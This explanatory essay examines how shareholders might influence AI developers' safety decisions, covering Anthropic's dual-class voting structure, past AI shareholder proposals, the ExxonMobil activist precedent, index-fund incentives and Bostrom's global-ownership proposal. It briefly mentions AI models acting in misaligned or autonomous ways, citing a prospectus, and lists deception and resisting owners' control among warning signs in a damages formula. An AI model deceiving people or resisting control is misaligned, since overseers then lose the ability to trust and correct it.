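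Finally, a listed company has to disclose a lot, which helps even people who own no shares. Anthropic's prospectus has 88 risk factors over 93 pages, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. In the first, Anthropic warns that its models have acted in "unintended, misaligned, or autonomous ways". A company that misleads investors can face lawsuits, so it has a reason to be accurate in a prospectus that it doesn't have in a blog post. But disclosure written for investors is mostly about investors' losses. thezvi complains that Anthropic mentions the risk to human existence only briefly in the filing and plays down both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety.

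### How proposals about AI have fared

The first-wave proposals that reached a vote at the large technology companies were modest. Some of the main ones are below, with rounded results.

| Company and meeting | What the proposal asked for | Votes in favour |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, December 2023 | A report on the risks of false information made with AI | About 21% |
| Amazon, May 2024 | A new board committee on AI | About 10% |
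| Meta, May 2024 | A report on the risks of false information made with AI | About 17% |
| Alphabet, June 2024 | A report on the risks of false information made with AI | About 18% |
| Microsoft, December 2024 | A report on where the company gets data to train AI | About 36% |

Outside shareholders supported the Meta and Alphabet proposals more than the results suggest, because the totals include the founders' votes. Mark Zuckerberg has about 61% of Meta's votes. If he opposed the proposal and everyone else voted, the 17% in favour came from the other 39%, so about 43% of outside votes supported it. Larry Page and Sergey Brin have slightly more than half of Alphabet's votes, and the same calculation gives at least 36% of outside votes in favour. The real figures are higher, since some outside shareholders didn't vote.

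That is respectable support for a first attempt, but none of these proposals asked a company to delay a model, accept outside safety tests or limit its computing power. Shareholders who will vote for a report may not support a delay that costs them money. The most popular proposal, on training data, appealed to people worried about copyright and privacy as well as to critics of AI. Support for social and environmental proposals then fell in 2025, partly because the largest funds had grown more sceptical.

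It is also hard to find a change that one of these votes caused. Microsoft began publishing a yearly report on responsible AI in May 2024, five months after the first vote in the table, but it had already promised the White House such reports in 2023. In February 2025, without a shareholder vote, Google dropped its pledge not to develop AI for weapons.

Shareholder proposals that lose can still be right about a danger and put it on record. The Straits Times reports that in August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety, after years of resisting shareholders who had raised the subject at annual meetings. Those shareholders could not make Zuckerberg act, and the payment came from legal pressure, but their proposals made it harder for the company to claim that nobody had warned it. A proposal about dangerous capabilities might do the same at an AI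 developer, although the developer might not get a chance to pay for the damage afterwards.

### What $10 billion buys at Anthropic

Suppose a philanthropist had spent $10 billion on Anthropic shares at the offer price of $83. That is

$10,000,000,000 ÷ $83 ≈ 120.5 million shares.

They would be Class A shares, with one vote each. Financial Express gives Daniela Amodei's 238 million shares as 3.2% of Class A after the listing, which implies that the class has about 7.4 billion. The underwriters, the banks that sold the offering, then used an option to buy 147 million more, as Anthropic (2026) announced when the sale closed. The philanthropist would own about 1.6% of the class. All Class A shares together have 49.9% of general votes, so the final share is

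1.6% × 0.499 ≈ 0.8%.

This vote counts towards three of the seven board seats. The philanthropist has no say over the four directors whom the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects, and buying more shares wouldn't help. The whole public offering, 1.127 billion shares for $93.5 billion, carries about 7.4% of general votes.

Trading Center's *Azioni Anthropic, raccolta da 119,5 miliardi e controllo separato* reports that Anthropic issued the Class F share, which carries 50.1% of general votes, to the founders' company for $7. The price means little, because the share has no claim on profits and nobody else could have bought it, but it does show how completely Anthropic has separated voting power from financial ownership.

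The founders also own ordinary shares. Financial Express puts each founder's personal holding at 1.6% of total voting power, or about 11% for the seven. If they all vote the same way, they have roughly 61% of general votes, about the same share as Zuckerberg has at Meta. These totals are slight overestimates because the personal figures include some options. If the founders voted together against a proposal to delay a model, it would fail with about 39% of the vote even if every other shareholder supported it.

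Reed Hastings, one of the trust's directors, set up a charitable fund that told Anthropic it might buy up to $300 million of shares in the offering. Those shares would carry around 0.02% of general votes, while his seat gives him one of the board's seven votes.

The philanthropist's shares would count for more in two situations. One is a deadlock among the founders, when their Class F votes generally follow the Class A votes, if enough of those are cast. The $10 billion stake would then in effect carry 1.6% of the vote, twice the usual figure. This matters only when the other shareholders are split too, but a vote about safety could well divide both groups.

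The Class F share will also end one day. Libnanews' *Anthropic* explains that a transition begins once there have been fewer than three eligible founders for 90 days in a row. Anthropic cancels the share 450 days later, about a year and a half after the number of eligible founders falls below three. Class A shareholders then decide general votes. But Mint points out that a founder can sell or give away 98% of the stock they held at the listing before losing their vote in the founders' company, so the founders' giving alone may not end the Class F share for many years.

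### Which companies outsiders can outvote

The details of Anthropic's structure are unusual, but other companies also keep control out of public shareholders' hands. The Tech Portal notes that Anthropic is a controlled company under the stock exchange's rules. Such a company doesn't need a majority of independent directors, and it may let insiders sit on the committee that nominates directors.

| Company | Who has the votes | Could outside shareholders replace most of the board? |
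|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | Page and Brin, slightly more than half | No, if the two agree |
| Meta | Zuckerberg, about 61% | No |
| SpaceX | Elon Musk, a majority | No |
| Anthropic | The founders' company, 50.1% of general votes; the trust elects four of seven directors | No |
| Microsoft | No controlling shareholder | Yes |
| Amazon | No controlling shareholder; Jeff Bezos has less than a tenth | Yes |

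The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* describes supervoting shares as common in technology, where they protect founders from shareholder pressure. Shareholders at Meta and Alphabet have repeatedly proposed giving every share one vote. Most outside votes at Meta have favoured the change, but Zuckerberg has defeated it each time.

Secure founder control can help or hurt safety, depending on the founder. It lets a founder delay a product without fearing the next annual meeting, which was part of the purpose at Anthropic. But it also protects a founder who dismisses the danger, and outside shareholders can't correct the founder in either case.

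### The ExxonMobil precedent

The best example of a small shareholder changing a very large company is Engine No. 1's campaign at ExxonMobil. In December 2020 Engine No. 1, a new investment firm, held about 0.02% of ExxonMobil, worth around $40 million. It argued that the company was unprepared for a world that used less oil, and it nominated four candidates for the twelve-member board. Shareholders elected three of them in May 2021.

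Engine No. 1 had too few votes of its own to matter much, so it persuaded other shareholders to support its candidates, starting with large public pension funds. BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, the three biggest managers of index funds, together held about a fifth of ExxonMobil, and each voted for some of the candidates. Every ExxonMobil share had one vote, and no founder had enough votes to block them.

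ExxonMobil's returns had been poor for years, and it lost about $22 billion in 2020. Engine No. 1 could therefore argue to shareholders who didn't care about the climate that the board was wasting their money. Its board candidates also knew the industry. One had run a large refining company, and another had led a Finnish refiner's move into renewable fuels.

This campaign would fail at Anthropic, Meta, Alphabet or SpaceX because of their voting structures. Microsoft and Amazon are better targets. They also matter to the developers they fund, because Microsoft has extensive rights to OpenAI's technology and Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest suppliers. A new Amazon director couldn't vote at Anthropic, but she could ask whether Amazon's contracts reward Anthropic for releasing models too soon.

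Microsoft and Amazon shareholders have done very well out of AI, so a challenger running rival candidates for the board can't easily claim that the current directors are failing them. The challenger would also need candidates who understand frontier AI and don't work for a competitor, and there are few of those. If AI investment started to lose money, a campaign for slower spending might win support from shareholders worried about returns, and safety could benefit as a side effect.

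Winning board seats doesn't guarantee that a company will change its strategy. After activist shareholders won three of the twelve seats on its board, ExxonMobil increased its planned spending on low-carbon projects, then agreed in 2023 to buy a large shale oil producer for about $60 billion. Three directors can raise a subject at every meeting, but they need four more votes for a majority.

### Why funds that own the whole market might care

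Engine No. 1 needed the index funds' support, and so would anyone who tried the same thing at an AI company. These funds buy shares in every company in an index, in proportion to each company's value. Anthropic will enter one of the most popular indexes, the Nasdaq-100, on 21 December 2026, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic To Enter Nasdaq-100 Alongside December Reconstitution* (2026). Investment products with more than $800 billion track that index, so they will hold about $8 billion of Anthropic's shares for every 1% of the index that Anthropic makes up.

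An investor who owns shares in every listed company has a reason to care about harm that one company does to others. Suppose a fund owns 5% of each company. An AI developer worth $1.1 trillion is considering a delay that would cost it $50 billion. The other companies are worth $60 trillion in total. The delay would cut by half a percentage point the chance of a disaster that would destroy the developer and a fifth of the other companies' value.

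The delay is a terrible deal for the developer's own shareholders, who would pay $50 billion to avoid an expected loss of $5.5 billion. But it would also save the other companies an expected loss of $60 billion. The fund's 5% share of the total saving is about $3.3 billion and its share of the cost is $2.5 billion, so it should vote for the delay on purely financial grounds.

Such a fund should also dislike races between developers, because an investor with equal stakes in two competitors doesn't mind which one succeeds. In the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, this corresponds to zero enmity, meaning that no team minds another team winning, and the teams then take full precautions.

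But the financial case for delay is weaker than it looks, because the other companies also expect to profit from AI. If the delayed model would have raised their value by 0.1%, the delay costs another $60 billion and is no longer worth it financially. A whole-market owner wants AI to be safe but also wants it soon, and which matters more depends on estimates that nobody can check. The calculation also counts only money, and a fund can't lose more than it owns, so the fund will still undervalue a disaster that kills people.

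Even a fund that accepted the argument would earn very little by acting on it. In the example, the delay leaves its clients about $800 million better off. A manager that charges 0.05% a year would collect roughly $400,000 more in fees, which wouldn't pay for many AI experts, let alone a campaign. Competing funds that did nothing would gain as much in proportion to their size.

The law also discourages large investors from pushing for change. An investor with more than 5% of a company can usually file a short disclosure form if it is passive. In February 2025 the SEC's staff warned that an investor might lose that option if it pressed a company to change, for instance by making its vote for directors depend on a particular policy. BlackRock and Vanguard briefly stopped meeting companies while they worked out what they could still say, and have since resumed more cautiously.

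Competition law is a more serious obstacle, because a shareholder in several AI developers could do the most good by getting them to slow down together. In November 2024 Texas and other states sued BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, accusing them of using their shares in competing coal companies to reduce coal production. A federal judge let most of the case go ahead in August 2025. Even if the case is weak, a lawyer who has read it will not advise an index fund to ask Alphabet and Anthropic for a joint pause. The fund could more safely ask both to support a law that applies to all developers.

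Funds that choose which shares they hold could threaten to sell instead. One suggestion is for a large fund manager to announce that it will sell a stated amount of Google stock unless Google moves a smaller sum from capabilities to safety. If the threat were credible, it might work, because complying would cost Google little. An index fund can't make such a threat credibly because it has to hold Google stock whatever the company does.

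### Bostrom's proposal for worldwide shareholding

The approaches above use shareholding to influence a company, but Nick Bostrom proposes using it to govern advanced AI itself. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025) proposes that private companies develop the technology while governments encourage people and states around the world to own shares in them. The companies would strengthen their governance and follow safety rules set by the host government, which would promise not to seize foreigners' holdings. Countries could add international agreements where possible.

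Bostrom compares his model with a secret national project like the one that built the atomic bomb, and with international bodies modelled on the physics laboratory CERN or the satellite organisation Intelsat. He concedes that his model is very imperfect. Its advantage is that companies, stock markets and property law already exist, whereas a new international body could take longer to negotiate than AI takes to arrive. A country that owns part of the leading developer also gains when that developer succeeds, so it has less reason to sabotage the company or start a dangerous project of its own.

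Wei Dai, who declined to invest in Anthropic, objects that the proposal would make the founders' and early investors' enormous gains look legitimate. He thinks many of those people have made human extinction more likely, and he finds it hard to accept that they should own so much of the future. He also worries about the incentive the proposal would create for those who come after them.

A defender of the plan replied that the ordinary economy seldom ties rewards to a person's effect on such risks, and that people who invested under the existing rules should generally keep what they earned. Governments could still tax those earnings, he said, for example with an extra 10% on incomes or capital gains above $1 trillion. But tax rates close to 100% would amount to confiscation and destroy the security that is supposed to attract foreign investors. Others wanted to go further, by heavily diluting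 early shareholders or requiring companies to reinvest most of the money in safety. It isn't obvious why founders would agree to either.

A worldwide campaign to buy AI shares might also give the companies more money to race with. Another participant pointed out that governments could limit themselves to buying existing shares, so that the money goes to the seller and not the company. This would reduce the problem but not remove it, because heavy buying raises the share price, and a company with a higher share price can raise more money when it next sells new shares.

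Spreading ownership also wouldn't make the owners want caution. They would gain from the companies' profits while strangers bore much of the risk. One remedy raised in the discussion is a formula for damages from the economist Robin Hanson:

*D* = (*M* + *H*) × *F*^*N*.

*H* is the harm to the victims, *M* is a fixed minimum above zero, and *F* is a multiplier greater than one. *N* counts how many of eight warning signs contributed to the harm, such as an AI that improves itself, deceives people on purpose or resists its owners' control. If *M* is $10 million, *H* is $90 million and *F* is 2, an accident with three of the signs costs the company $800 million. With all eight, it costs $25.6 billion. A selfish shareholder would have a reason to ask about deception before the harm became large. A company can't pay out more than it has, so it would need insurance for the worst cases, and nobody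 could collect damages after an accident that killed everyone.

A bigger difference between the proposal and the current market is how much control shareholders have. Anthropic's listing gave the world's investors a claim on its profits but almost no power over its decisions. A government that invested $10 billion of its citizens' savings in the company would have 0.8% of general votes, like the philanthropist. That investment may still give a small country some of the economic benefit, and perhaps a reason not to sabotage the leader, which is much of what Bostrom wants. If shareholders are also supposed to govern the technology, somebody would have to persuade the founders to give up votes they created only weeks before the public could buy shares.
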